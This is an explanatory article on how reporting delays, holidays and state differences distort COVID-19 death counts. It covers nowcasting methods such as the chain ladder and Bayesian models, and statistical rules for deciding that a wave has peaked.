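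However, counts by date of report are slower to show a change in trend. In *Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators*, Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues (2023) compared US COVID-19 series from April 2022 to March 2023. Trends in deaths lagged hospital admissions by 8 days when counted by date of death and by 21 days when counted by date of report. The comparison was retrospective, so a forecaster at the time would have lost some of the 13-day advantage of date-of-death counts while waiting for death certificates.

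Reporting delays also flatten the peak by spreading deaths from the worst days over later dates. In Florida's two previous COVID-19 surges, peaks by date of death were 25% and 8% higher than peaks by date of report, according to the Miami Herald's *Florida changed its COVID-19 data, creating an 'artificial decline' in recent deaths* (2021).

The newspaper was investigating a change Florida made during the Delta wave. On 10 August 2021, the state began reporting deaths to the CDC by date of death instead of date of record. By the end of the month, its figures showed an average of 46 new deaths a day over the previous week, while the old method would have given 262.

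The Florida Department of Health (2021) denied that the decline was artificial. It argued that counting by date of death was most accurate and that both it and CDC had made clear in their reports that the figures were provisional. It quoted Jason Salemi, a University of South Florida epidemiologist who had told the Herald that the curve by date of death was "the most accurate you can get". But Salemi had also said that this curve was less useful for following the pandemic in real time, because in a big surge it would go down while deaths by date of report went up.

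The Herald was right about the newest weeks, although the department's account was correct for completed ones. The department's weekly report listed 389 deaths for the latest week, while its running total had risen by 1,727 since the previous report. A reader who took the 389 as a sign that deaths were falling would have mistaken the reporting delay for a decline.

### Batches and holidays

Counts by date of report can also show a false decline after an office clears a backlog. Suppose weekly reports would have been 400, 380, 360 and 340, but an office adds 200 old records to the third week. That week's count becomes 560, so the next week's 340 looks like a 39% fall.

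Reporting deaths in batches distorts daily counts even more. In August 2021, the CDC updated Florida's past deaths only on Mondays and Thursdays, and the Herald reported that the state's total could rise by eight one day and 901 the next.

Public holidays are a particular problem because many respiratory waves peak in midwinter. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) bases its weekly figures for England and Wales mainly on the date of registration. The ONS's *Deaths registered weekly in England and Wales, provisional* (2024) lists 7,447 registrations in the week ending 29 December 2023, when offices closed for Christmas Day and Boxing Day. Registrations rose by 60% to 11,946 the next week, even though offices closed again for New Year's Day. Most of the increase was probably due to offices registering delayed deaths from the week before.

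A single holiday closure can create a false decline. Death registrations fell by 22%, from 12,484 to 9,765, in the week of the early May holiday in 2025, according to ONS (2025). ONS also reported that the median time from death to registration rose from seven days to nine around Easter 2024.

These effects made the COVID-19 wave of winter 2020–21 hard to interpret. Registered COVID-19 deaths fell in five English regions in the week to Christmas Day, according to the Inverness Courier's *One in four deaths in week up to Christmas involved coronavirus*, but this was poor evidence of a peak. Two weeks later, the count for England and Wales was 6,057, up 92.7% in a single week, the Jersey Evening Post reported. That rise was equally poor evidence of how fast deaths were growing.

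Comparing each week with the same week in past years helps only if the weeks have the same number of holidays. Total death registrations in Christmas week 2020 were 44.8% above the five-year average. ONS noted that the week contained one bank holiday in 2020 but two in each of the previous four years. One in four of the deaths involved COVID-19, so the difference in holidays can explain only part of the increase.

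A holiday can also make it hard to tell whether deaths have really begun to fall. In the week to 6 May 2022, registered COVID-19 deaths in England and Wales fell by 35% to 735, the first fall in nine weeks. The Independent noted that most register offices had closed for the Monday holiday, which obscured the trend. In such a week, it is safest to wait for later registrations or to check the counts by date of death, which ONS also publishes. ONS (2026) has released a table of deaths by week of occurrence and week of registration from 2015 to January 2026, so analysts can measure the delay around past holidays.

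Holidays still affect counts sorted by date of death, because records arrive late and leave the newest weeks even less complete than usual. *Estimation of delay-adjusted all-cause excess mortality in the USA* lists the time of year among the causes of incomplete US counts. The completeness averages from Cisewski and colleagues cover a whole year, so they can be too high for a holiday period. If closures cut completeness two weeks back from 52.7% to 40% and leave the week before unaffected, true deaths would have to grow by 82% in a week for the raw count to rise.

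### Slow states and missing weeks

National averages also hide large differences between states. Two weeks after death, completeness for pneumonia, influenza and COVID-19 in 2023 ranged from 28.7% in Louisiana to 82.2% in New York state outside New York City. After eight weeks, it ranged from 86.5% in New Mexico to 99.1% in Maine.

The same wave can therefore appear to grow in one state and shrink in another. If deaths grew by 20% a week in both Louisiana and New York State outside New York City, they would rise by 44% over two weeks. But in New York the raw count for two weeks ago would be 24% higher than the count for four weeks ago, while in Louisiana it would be 30% lower.

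NCHS removes some of the least reliable figures by withholding weeks in which a state's count is below 50% of the expected number, according to *NCHS Mortality Data* by CMU Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University. NCHS also withholds counts from one to nine to protect privacy.

Weeks kept under the 50% rule can still be less than half complete. NCHS bases the expected number on average deaths from all causes in the same week of 2017–2019, and a severe wave can raise actual deaths well above that average. If the expected number for a state is 1,000 and 1,400 people die, the week passes once 500 records have arrived, when it is only 36% complete.

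The privacy rule can leave a small state's latest weeks blank. If 12 people die of COVID-19 in a week and only half of the records have arrived, the count is six, so NCHS withholds it. Treating these blanks as zeros when adding up the states makes the false decline steeper.

### Deaths as a share of all deaths

CDC adopted the virus's share of all deaths as a measure partly because late records distort it less than they distort the count, according to Silk, Scobie and colleagues (2023) in *COVID-19 Surveillance After Expiration of the Public Health Emergency Declaration*. The share also matches the measure CDC already used for influenza.

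The next table uses the growing wave again and adds 57,000 deaths a week from other causes, roughly the US level. Total deaths in the database are calculated from the 2023 completeness for all causes.

| Weeks since death | Deaths in the database | Share in the database | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,758 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 1,811 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 1,574 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 477 | 5.9% | 5.9% |

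The raw count falls after week 3, but the share keeps rising. Between three weeks back and two weeks back, the reported share rises if the true share grows by more than about 0.5%, while the raw count rises only if deaths grow by more than 38%.

The method works less well when certificates that name the virus take longer to code. Blanton, Mustaquim and colleagues (2017), in *Influenza Activity*, reported that pneumonia and influenza made up a larger share of hand-coded records than of machine-coded ones. The first published percentages could therefore be too low. Suppose software codes 80% of a week's records, and 7% of those involve pneumonia or influenza. Staff later code the other 20%, and 12% of those do, which brings the week's share to 8%. If the previous week's records are fully coded and its true share was 7.5%, the increase to 8% first appears as a drop to 7%.

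Dugan, Blanton and colleagues (2017), in *Influenza Activity*, repeated the warning at the start of the following season. The bias is probably smaller now that software codes more of the records. In 2023, completeness after two weeks was 52.7% for pneumonia, influenza and COVID-19 deaths and 53.6% for deaths from all causes. At those rates, a true share of 10% would appear as 9.8%.

That close match is partly a coincidence, though. Injuries caused about 10% of US deaths in 2023, and almost none of those records were available after two weeks. If injury deaths are excluded, the figures from Cisewski and colleagues imply that records were about 60% complete for illnesses other than pneumonia, influenza and COVID-19. Records of deaths from those three thus still arrived later than records for other illnesses, which lowered the share, but the missing injury deaths raised it by a similar amount.

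Differences in reporting speed between states can also bias the national share. Suppose two states each have 5,000 deaths in a week, and the virus causes 10% of deaths in one and 4% in the other. The true combined share is 7%. If the first state has sent 30% of its records and the second has sent 80%, the database contains 310 virus deaths out of 5,500, or 5.6%. A wave that moves from fast-reporting states to slow ones can therefore appear to decline even when measured by share. Analyzing each state separately avoids this, but the counts are smaller and vary more by chance.

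## Estimating recent weeks before the records are complete

Nowcasts estimate recent deaths using how quickly death records arrived in the past. They work well for weeks that already have most of their records and poorly for the newest week, where a change in the trend would first appear.

### The reporting triangle

Forecasters have to save successive files of death counts and compare them, because a single file does not show how late the records were. Each of NHS England's daily files on COVID-19 hospital deaths covered the deaths reported in the latest 24 hours, sorted by date of death. *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases* (Stoner, Economou and Halliday, 2020) describes combining these files to show how many of each day's deaths appeared after one day, two days and so on.

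Statisticians arrange the death counts in a reporting triangle, with a row for each week of death and a column for each week of delay. In this made-up example, all records arrive within four weeks. The numbers in italics are estimates for cells whose data have not yet arrived.

| Week of death | Arrived in 1st week | 2nd week | 3rd week | 4th week | Recorded so far | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
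| 1 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 22 | 98 | 72 | 48 | 240 | 240 |
| 3 | 33 | 117 | 90 | 60 | 300 | 300 |
| 4 | 35 | 145 | 108 | *72* | 288 | 360 |
| 5 | 40 | 160 | *120* | *80* | 200 | 400 |
| 6 | 52 | *208* | *156* | *104* | 52 | 520 |

The simplest way to fill the empty corner is the chain ladder, which insurers use to estimate claims that customers have not yet filed. It works from left to right:

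1. For weeks 1 to 5, 150 records arrived in the first week and 600 in the second, four times as many. Week 6 has 52 first-week records, so it should gain 4 × 52 = 208 in its second week.
2. For weeks 1 to 4, 550 records arrived in the first two weeks and 330 in the third, a ratio of 0.6. Week 5 has 200 records so far and should gain 120. Week 6 should have 260 by then and gain 156.
3. For weeks 1 to 3, the fourth week added a quarter to the records already there. Applying that ratio to weeks 4, 5 and 6 completes the table.

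The recorded totals peak in week 3, but the estimated totals rise every week.

The forecaster has to choose the longest reporting delay to allow for. If it is too short, the estimates leave out the records that arrive last. Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, found that most teams underestimated the importance of very long delays, which made their nowcasts slightly too low. The error could be larger for US deaths from pneumonia, influenza and COVID-19, since about 15% of those records take more than four weeks to arrive.

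### Dividing by completeness

The ratios in the example mean that a week's records are 10% complete after one week, 50% after two and 80% after three. A forecaster who already knows these percentages can skip the triangle:

estimated deaths = recorded deaths ÷ completeness

For week 6, that is 52 ÷ 0.10 = 520, the same as before.

This calculation assumes that records arrive as fast now as they did in the past, and it can fail badly when they don't. *Nowcasting COVID‐19 deaths in England by age and region* (Seaman, Samartsidis and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. By Monday 29 June 2020, health officials had reported nine deaths among people aged 75 and over for Saturday 27 June. On average, 60% of deaths in this age group were reported within two days, which gives an estimate of 15 deaths. But few reports arrived on Sundays and Mondays, and the estimates for the preceding days were all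 above 60. A fuller model that accounted for both facts estimated 63 deaths, with a 95% interval of roughly 45 to 90.

### Why the newest week is a poor guide to direction

In the growing US wave described earlier, the database held 477 deaths for the newest week and 1,574 for the week before. At 52.7% completeness, the earlier week's total would be about 2,990 deaths. The estimate for the newest week depends heavily on the assumed completeness. Cisewski and colleagues found an average of 13.3% for 2023.

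| Assumed completeness | Estimated deaths in newest week | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,770 | +60% |
| 13.3% | 3,590 | +20% |
| 17% | 2,806 | −6% |

The estimated growth rate turns negative if the assumed completeness is above 16%, which is less than three percentage points above the average. A week of slow reporting in a few large states could shift the true completeness by that much, so the newest count can't show whether deaths are rising or falling.

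The estimate for the week before is much more useful. At 2,990 deaths, it is 20% above the previous week's estimate of 2,488. The estimates would show a fall instead of a rise only if that week's records were more than 63% complete, rather than 52.7%. With these delays, a forecaster can therefore judge fairly well whether deaths were rising or falling up to two weeks ago, but not more recently.

In small states, chance also makes the estimate less reliable. If 20 people die in a week, the first file will usually contain only two or three of their records, and each one adds 7.5 deaths to the estimate.

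### Estimating the delay and the curve together

More elaborate nowcasts estimate the reporting delay and the course of the epidemic in a single model. Bergström, Günther and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nowcasting with leading indicators applied to COVID-19 fatalities in Sweden*, used this structure for daily deaths:

expected number of deaths on day *t* reported after *d* days = λ(*t*) × *p*(*t*, *d*)

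Here λ(*t*) is the expected number of deaths on day *t*, and *p*(*t*, *d*) is the probability that a death on that day takes *d* days to appear in the data. The model assumes that λ is usually close to its value the day before. It lets the delay change over time and differ between days of the week.

The method is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and gives more weight to those that fit the data. It produces a large set of possible death curves. A 95% interval for a given day covers the middle 95% of the curves' values on that day.

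Estimating everything together lets the model use older deaths to interpret newer ones. If unusually few of last week's deaths are reported on a given day, reporting is probably slow, so a low count for yesterday is weak evidence that deaths have fallen. Very few reports arrived in England on Tuesday 26 May 2020, for example. Seaman and colleagues' model allows for such days by estimating a separate effect for each reporting day.

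It also allows the delay to change gradually. Among people aged 75 and over, delays shortened until the epidemic peaked in mid-April 2020 and then lengthened. A nowcast using a fixed delay from earlier weeks would have been too high before the peak, because records were arriving faster than assumed. After the peak, a nowcast using the delay estimated around the peak would have been too low and exaggerated the fall.

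### How accurate nowcasts of deaths have been

Nowcasting can reverse the apparent direction of an epidemic. On 1 February 2022, reported COVID-19 deaths in Sweden seemed to be falling, but data from two months later showed they had been rising. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues, 2021) found that raw death counts in Brazil misleadingly put the reproduction number below 1, and that nowcasting came closer to the truth.

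Bergström and colleagues tested three models on Swedish deaths from October 2020 to May 2021, when about 40 people a day were dying. The first used only death reports and assumed that deaths stay close to the previous day's level. The second replaced that assumption with a link to intensive care admissions two weeks earlier. The third kept the assumption and added the change in admissions. They ran each model as it would have run on 117 reporting days and scored its estimates for the latest seven days. Their main score, the continuous ranked probability score, is similar to the WIS, and lower scores are better.

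| Model | Score | Share of outcomes inside 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Death reports only | 6.53 | 95.9% |
| Death reports and change in intensive care admissions | 6.28 | 95.0% |
| Intensive care link without the day-to-day assumption | 7.04 | 88.5% |

Adding admissions improved the score by only 3.9%, and the model without them did very slightly better on another measure, the log score. Adding reported cases did not help. In early January 2021, admissions fell faster than deaths, probably because vaccination had begun. As a result, the combined model underestimated deaths for about two weeks before it adjusted.

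Seaman and colleagues ran a larger evaluation in England. They made a nowcast every five days from June 2020 to March 2021 for the whole country and for each of seven regions, 448 in all, and compared each one with the deaths known 42 days later. For people aged 75 and over in England, who averaged 166 deaths a day, the estimate for the previous day was on average 1.4 deaths too high. The 95% intervals contained the true number 93% of the time for the previous day, but 88% of the time for days four to seven days back. The small average error is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of accuracy at turning points, because overestimates in one phase of a wave can cancel underestimates in another.

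The evidence from Germany is weaker. In *Nowcasting fatal COVID-19 infections on a regional level in Germany*, Schneble, De Nicola and colleagues (2020) grouped deaths by the date the infection was registered, so their delay included the time from registration to death as well as any delay in reporting the death. By 14 May 2020, 25 people whose infections were registered on 5 May had died, and the model predicted that the total would reach about 50. Its estimates also suggested that fatal infections had stopped falling in early May, which the raw counts did not show. The researchers checked how well the model fitted the data they had, but did not compare its nowcasts with later counts.

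### Do complex methods beat simple ones?

The Bayesian models take more time and expertise to run than the chain ladder. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, compared versions of the chain ladder on German COVID-19 hospitalisations, and compared them with more complex models on norovirus cases in England. The table shows each method's weighted interval score (WIS) divided by that of the standard chain ladder on the same data, so a value below 1 means the method did better than the standard chain ladder.

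| Data | Method | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| German hospitalisations | Chain ladder with twice as much past data | 0.94 |
| German hospitalisations | Chain ladder with half as much past data | 1.08 |
| German hospitalisations | Separate chain ladder for each weekday | 0.93 |
| German hospitalisations | National delays applied to each age group | 1.14 |
| English norovirus | Statistical model with smooth trends | 0.65 |
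| English norovirus | Bayesian model | 0.89 |
| English norovirus | Separate chain ladder for each weekday | 1.26 to 1.51 |
| English norovirus | Last week's counts repeated | 2.29 |

The best complex model scored 35% better than the chain ladder on norovirus, but no single refinement helped everywhere. Treating weekdays separately improved the German nowcasts but made the English ones worse, probably because it required older data and the delays had changed since then. Using national delays for every age group more than doubled the error for children under five, whose records arrived faster than average.

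Death counts can pose a similar problem when they combine deaths from places with different reporting delays. In Sweden, hospitals and elderly care had different reporting patterns, so Altmejd, Rocklöv and Wallin (2023) corrected for the mix of the two in *Nowcasting COVID-19 Statistics Reported with Delay*. Johnson and colleagues did not include deaths in their comparison, and their rankings may not apply to US death certificates, which arrive much more slowly than the norovirus reports did.

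### How smoothing can hide or invent a turn

When a week has few records, a joint model relies mostly on its assumption about how the curve behaves. Suppose the newest records alone give an estimate with a standard error of 25%, while the curve can usually predict the next week to within 10%. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives the records this much influence:

0.10² ÷ (0.10² + 0.25²) = 14%

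The curve's prediction gets the other 86% of the weight. The table shows the results under three assumptions if 3,000 people died last week and the estimate from the newest records happens to be correct.

| Assumption about the curve | Curve predicts | True deaths | Nowcast | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 15% a week | 3,450 | 2,400 | 3,300 | +10% |
| Deaths stay level | 3,000 | 3,600 | 3,080 | +3% |
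| Growth keeps slowing, from +5% to −5% | 2,850 | 3,150 | 2,890 | −4% |

In the first row, deaths have dropped by 20% but the nowcast still rises. In the second, deaths are growing rapidly but the nowcast shows a plateau. In the third, the nowcast shows a peak that has not happened.

These errors shrink as more records arrive. If the standard error of the records falls to 5% a week later, their weight rises to 80% and the first nowcast drops from 3,300 to about 2,610, so the turn becomes visible a week late.

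The Swedish model is closest to the second row, since it assumes each day's deaths will be near the previous day's. The model in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) is closer to the first, because it penalises changes in the growth rate. Its estimates were worst when growth changed quickly, as it often does around a peak. With less smoothing, the estimates would respond sooner, but more random variation would look like real change.

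### Holidays

Holidays can make a nowcast too low and then too high. Suppose 1,000 people die every week and half of the records normally arrive within two weeks. Over Christmas, only 40% do. The database then holds 400 deaths, and dividing by the usual 50% gives 800, a false fall of 20%. If the model switches to the 40% rate just as reporting returns to normal, it divides the next week's 500 records by 40% and estimates 1,250 deaths, 25% too high.

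A model that averages over many weeks would avoid most of the second error, because one holiday week out of 15 lowers its estimate of completeness only from 50% to 49.3%. It would still make the first error, because it does not account for the Christmas slowdown.

*Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) evaluated nowcasts of doctor's visits and hospitalisations for respiratory infections. The nowcasts performed well overall, but the Christmas break made some models' estimates too high in early January. The study did not cover deaths, but death registration also slows over Christmas, and an upward error at that time could hide the peak of a midwinter wave.

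Forecasters can reduce the problem by accounting for the calendar in their models. Bergström and colleagues set the probability of a report to zero on days when the Swedish agency published nothing, and Altmejd and colleagues measured delays in working days. In *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations*, Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026) removed weeks with no initial data from the triangle, which handled the missing German release between Christmas and New Year. US death records are harder to correct this way because offices in different states may close on different days, and the flow of records slows without stopping completely.

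### Carrying the uncertainty into the forecast

A forecast that treats the nowcast as an exact count will be too confident. In the US example, the three completeness assumptions imply different levels and different growth rates. If growth continued at the same rate for another week, they would lead to these forecasts:

| Assumed completeness | Deaths in newest week | Growth rate | Forecast for next week |
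|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,770 | +60% | 7,620 |
| 13.3% | 3,590 | +20% | 4,310 |
| 17% | 2,806 | −6% | 2,640 |

The highest nowcast is 1.7 times the lowest, but the highest forecast is 2.9 times the lowest. An error in the newest count affects both the starting level and the growth rate, so the resulting forecast error grows with each week ahead.

Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle ran each of their forecasting models on 39 possible versions of the incomplete weeks and combined that model's results into one forecast. To build the versions, they took 39 values from across the nowcast's range for each week, then joined the lowest values for all the weeks into one version, the next lowest into another, and so on. Joining the values this way is somewhat arbitrary, because the nowcast does not show whether a high estimate for one week tends to go with a high estimate for the next. The researchers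 expected this to matter little because only the newest week needed large corrections. It could matter more for US deaths, where the second-newest week is also missing nearly half its records.

Forecasts that used the nowcasts were more accurate than forecasts that discarded the newest week, and only slightly less accurate than forecasts made with complete data. But the first German release already contained about 75% of a week's hospitalisations. Only 13% of US death records are available after one week, so including the newest week would probably improve forecasts of US deaths much less.

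Schneble and colleagues used a simpler check, refitting their trend to the upper and lower ends of the nowcast's range. The results differed mainly in the last ten days. Their central estimate was flat, but the upper estimate rose strongly, so they could not rule out a new increase in fatal infections.

Bayesian nowcasts can also give the probability that deaths are rising, which is the share of the possible curves that go up. Seaman and colleagues calculated it for 29 June 2020 by comparing deaths in the latest one to seven days with deaths in the same number of days before. Many of the probabilities were around 0.5, which means that a rise and a fall were about equally likely under the model.

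## Deciding from the data that the peak has passed

Each week, a forecaster can declare that deaths have peaked or wait for another count. Declaring the peak before it happens is a false alarm, and each week of waiting after it adds to the detection delay. In late February 2012, after a week in which about 100,000 Swedes were ill with influenza, it was still impossible to say whether the season had peaked, according to The Local's *Record high number of flu cases in Sweden* (2012). Annika Linde, the state epidemiologist, thought the peak was near because so many people were already ill.

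Frisén (2007), in *Optimal Sequential Surveillance for Finance, Public Health, and Other Areas*, calls this type of problem sequential surveillance and distinguishes it from hypothesis testing. An analyst usually runs a hypothesis test once, on a finished data set, but a forecaster checks for a peak every week, so the chance of error accumulates. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks have about a 40% chance of producing at least one.

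### Counting consecutive falls

The simplest rule is to declare that the peak has passed after weekly deaths fall once, or two or three times in a row. French influenza surveillance uses a similar rule to declare the start of an epidemic, requiring two consecutive weeks above a threshold, according to *Influenza epidemics observed in primary care from 1984 to 2017 in France*.

A single weekly fall in deaths is weak evidence that the peak has passed, because weekly counts vary by chance. Statisticians often describe this variation with the Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the expected count. Suppose expected deaths grow by 10%, from 100 one week to 110 the next. The difference between the two counts has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of √(100 + 110), or about 14.5, so the count falls about 24% of the time. If expected deaths grow from 1,000 to 1,100, the mean difference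 is 100 and the standard deviation is about 46, so the count falls only about 1.5% of the time. A peak is therefore harder to detect in a small state than in a whole country.

Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson model predicts, because care-home outbreaks cause clusters of deaths and cold weather affects many people at once. If such factors add a standard deviation of 5% to each week's count, the chance of a false fall rises from 24% to about 26% in the smaller series, and from 1.5% to about 12% in the larger one. Pooling more deaths reduces Poisson variation but not variation shared across the whole country.

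Two falls in a row are much stronger evidence that the peak has passed than one. If the underlying trend is 10% weekly growth from 100 deaths, the chance of a fall the next week is about 24%, but the chance of falls in both of the next two weeks is about 1.5%. This is lower than the 6% given by multiplying 24% by itself because a fall often leaves the count unusually low, which makes a rise the following week more likely.

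False alarms are more common when growth has nearly stopped. The table shows how often each rule would produce one over six weeks in which expected deaths stay level. The last two columns show how often each rule would detect a real peak as early as the rule allows, if deaths then fell by 10% a week. All the figures assume that the weekly counts have only Poisson variation.

| Falls required | False alarm in six level weeks | Earliest possible detection, peak of 100 deaths | Earliest possible detection, peak of 1,000 deaths |
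|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99% | 76% | 99% |
| 2 | 52% | 52% | 97% |
| 3 | 11% | 33% | 95% |

Requiring three consecutive falls is reasonable for the larger series, since it removes most false alarms and rarely takes longer than the minimum three weeks. For the smaller series, the rule would miss the earliest possible detection date two times in three, because a single chance rise restarts the count.

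### Choosing a threshold

More elaborate methods score the strength of the evidence that deaths have started to fall, and the forecaster declares that the peak has passed when the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold, like requiring more weekly falls, reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

Braca, Gaglione and colleagues (2020), in *Decision Support for the Quickest Detection of Critical COVID-19 Phases*, measured this trade-off with COVID-19 infection data from several countries. In every country, the false-alarm rate fell exponentially as the average delay grew:

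false-alarm rate ∝ exp(−ω × delay)

The constant ω differed between countries. If one more week of delay cut false alarms to a third, two more weeks would cut them to a ninth. The study's values of ω can't be used for the peak in deaths because it examined the second wave of infections, but the same kind of trade-off applies.

Forecasters can choose the threshold by deciding how many false alarms to accept over a given period. For example, *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) uses thresholds that give a 5% or 1% chance of wrongly detecting an increase in the slope of daily COVID-19 cases within a year. According to the paper, the true chance may be higher with few observations, because the usual normal approximation understates the risk of extreme values.

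Readers told that deaths have peaked need to know how likely this is to be true. This probability, called the predictive value of the alarm, depends on how plausible a peak was before the alarm. For example, if a series of about 100 deaths a week is either growing or falling by 10% a week, an alarm is more likely to be right when a fall was already plausible.

| Rule | Predictive value if the prior chance of a decline is 10% | Predictive value if it is 50% |
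|---|---|---|
| One fall | 26% | 76% |
| Two falls | 79% | 97% |

Two weekly falls in deaths are less convincing early in a wave than at a time when most past waves had already peaked. Some methods include this prior information directly. *Sequential Detection Framework for Real-time Biosurveillance Based on Shiryaev–Roberts Procedure*, by Zamba and Tsiamyrtzis, assigns a prior probability to each possible time of change and adds up the evidence for all of them. The prior can be misleading if a wave is unusually early or late.

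Many detection methods also need a stable period for comparison. *TWIN* (2025) presents statistical tests with guaranteed limits on false positives and applies them to daily COVID-19 test results, using the 31 days of May 2020 as the baseline. A growing wave has no such baseline because deaths change every week before the peak. *Comparison of sequential monitoring methods for environmental time series* notes that methods for detecting a change in level are suited to series that are stable for a while, but not to series that rise and fall in cycles.

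### Comparing a rise with a rise and fall

One way around this problem is to compare how well the counts fit a curve that is still rising and one that has risen and then fallen. Bock, Andersson and Frisén (2007), in *Statistical Surveillance of Epidemics*, developed such a method for laboratory-confirmed influenza in Sweden. It assumes that cases rise until the peak and fall afterwards, but does not assume a particular rate.

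They avoided a more specific curve because Swedish seasons differed too much. *Predictions by early indicators of the time and height of yearly influenza* (Andersson, Kühlmann-Berenzon and colleagues, 2007) estimated that the peaks of eight seasons ranged from 52 to 355 weekly cases and came between late December and late March. A related report, *Modeling influenza incidence for the purpose of on-line monitoring* (Andersson, Bock and Frisén, 2007), found that exponential curves fitted the data better than earlier models, but that their parameters varied considerably from year to year.

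The comparison uses a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one explanation fits the data than another:

likelihood ratio = probability of the counts under the best rise-and-fall curve ÷ probability of the counts under the best rising curve

If the counts vary around the curve with a normal distribution, which the related report considers reasonable near the peak, this becomes:

likelihood ratio = exp[(*S*₁ − *S*₂) ÷ 2σ²]

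Here *S*₁ is the sum of squared differences between the counts and the best rising curve, *S*₂ is the same sum for the best rise-and-fall curve, and σ is the standard deviation of the counts around the curve.

Suppose weekly deaths are 60, 80, 100, 90, 81, 73, 66 and 59, with a standard deviation of 10. The rise-and-fall curve fits these counts exactly, so *S*₂ is zero. A rising curve can stay level but cannot fall, so its best fit replaces the falling counts with their average. After the first fall, it replaces 100 and 90 with 95 and 95. Those two counts are each 5 away from the curve, so *S*₁ is 25 + 25 = 50 and the ratio is exp(50/200) = 1.28. The forecaster repeats the comparison each week with one more count.

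| Week | Deaths | Level of the rising curve from week 3 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 4 | 90 | 95 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 81 | 90.3 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 73 | 86 | 7.6 |
| 7 | 66 | 82 | 38 |
| 8 | 59 | 78.4 | 347 |

With a threshold of 10, the forecaster would declare in week 7, after four falls, that the peak had passed. If every count were ten times larger, with only Poisson variation, the ratio would already be 12 after the first fall.

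This method accounts for the size of each fall, unlike a count of consecutive falls. If deaths dropped by 25% a week from the same peak of 100, the ratio would pass 10 after two falls instead of four. *Turning point detection using non-parametric statistical surveillance* also found, in a theoretical analysis, that a steeper fall after the peak shortens the expected delay. Its simulations produced more false alarms when the underlying curve was not smooth.

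The method also keeps earlier evidence when a rise interrupts the decline. If the counts after 100 were 85, 87 and 72, a rule requiring two consecutive falls would not yet be met, but the likelihood ratio would be about 7, nearly as high as after three uninterrupted falls in the table.

The rise-and-fall curve can match any rising curve by placing its peak in the latest week, so the ratio is never below 1, and chance alone often pushes it higher. Reaching a threshold of 10 therefore does not mean that a peak is ten times as likely as continued growth. Forecasters have to simulate waves that are still growing to find out how often a given threshold would cause a false alarm.

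Bock and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and reported that it had useful statistical properties. They then applied it to seven periods of Swedish influenza data. Seven periods can illustrate the method but are too few to measure its false-alarm rate. Even if a method produced no false alarms in seven seasons, its true rate could still be as high as 35% per season, at the 95% confidence level.

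Economists have a similar problem with business cycles, which also vary too much in shape to fit a fixed curve easily. *On monotonicity and early warnings with applications in economics* presents a method for detecting turning points in monthly business indicators without assuming a fixed curve.

Andersson, in *Monitoring System for Detecting Starts and Declines of Influenza Epidemics*, compared a method that doesn't assume a fixed curve with the optimal likelihood-ratio method, which has the shortest expected delay for a given probability of a false alarm but requires the true shape of the curve. In simulated influenza outbreaks, the more flexible method was less likely to detect an outbreak that began just after monitoring started. But when the fixed curve was wrong, the method that relied on it detected early outbreaks poorly, and its late alarms had low predictive value. Although these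 results concern the start of a wave, they are still a reason to prefer the flexible method at the peak, where the shape also varies from season to season.

### Estimating the growth rate

Another approach is to estimate the growth rate and the probability that it is negative, which gives readers more information than a yes-or-no alarm. *FluDetWeb* (Conesa, López-Quílez and colleagues, 2009) is an early example for influenza. Users enter weekly incidence rates, and the system returns the probability that an epidemic is under way. If that probability is above 50%, it also returns the probability of an increase.

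A simple version fits a straight line to the logarithm of recent weekly deaths:

log(expected deaths in week *t*) = *a* + *rt*

The slope *r* is approximately the weekly growth rate when changes are small. If the errors are roughly normal and the forecaster has no prior reason to expect a rise or a fall, the probability that deaths are falling is:

probability of decline = Φ(−estimated *r* ÷ standard error)

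Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With about 100 deaths a week and only Poisson variation, an estimated decline of 5% a week gives these results:

| Weeks used | Standard error of growth rate | Probability of decline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.1% | 76% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 87% |
| 6 | 2.4% | 98% |

Extra variation would widen the standard errors and bring the probabilities closer to 50%. Uncertainty about the incomplete recent weeks would do the same, and the forecaster should carry it over from the nowcast.

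The forecaster still has to choose a threshold. *Understanding and monitoring the evolution of the Covid-19 epidemic* (2020), which used medical emergency calls in the Paris area to detect growth, describes setting it to limit either the probability of a false alarm or the probability of a missed one. The researchers chose to limit false alarms.

With death counts, avoiding false alarms can conflict with detecting real declines. With a four-week trend and 100 deaths a week, keeping the chance of a false alarm at 5% when deaths are level means declaring a decline only if the estimated growth rate is below −7.4%. Missing no more than 5% of real declines of 5% a week would mean declaring one whenever the estimate is below +2.4%, even if it suggests growth. At 1,000 deaths a week, a threshold of −2.5% achieves both aims.

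Using more weeks reduces random error but makes the estimate slower to reflect a change in trend. Suppose the last four weekly changes in deaths are roughly +15%, +5%, −5% and −15%. A line fitted to all five weeks is flat, which gives a 50% probability of decline even though deaths have already fallen for two weeks. A line fitted to the last three weeks falls 10% a week, which gives a 92% probability of decline if there are about 100 deaths a week.

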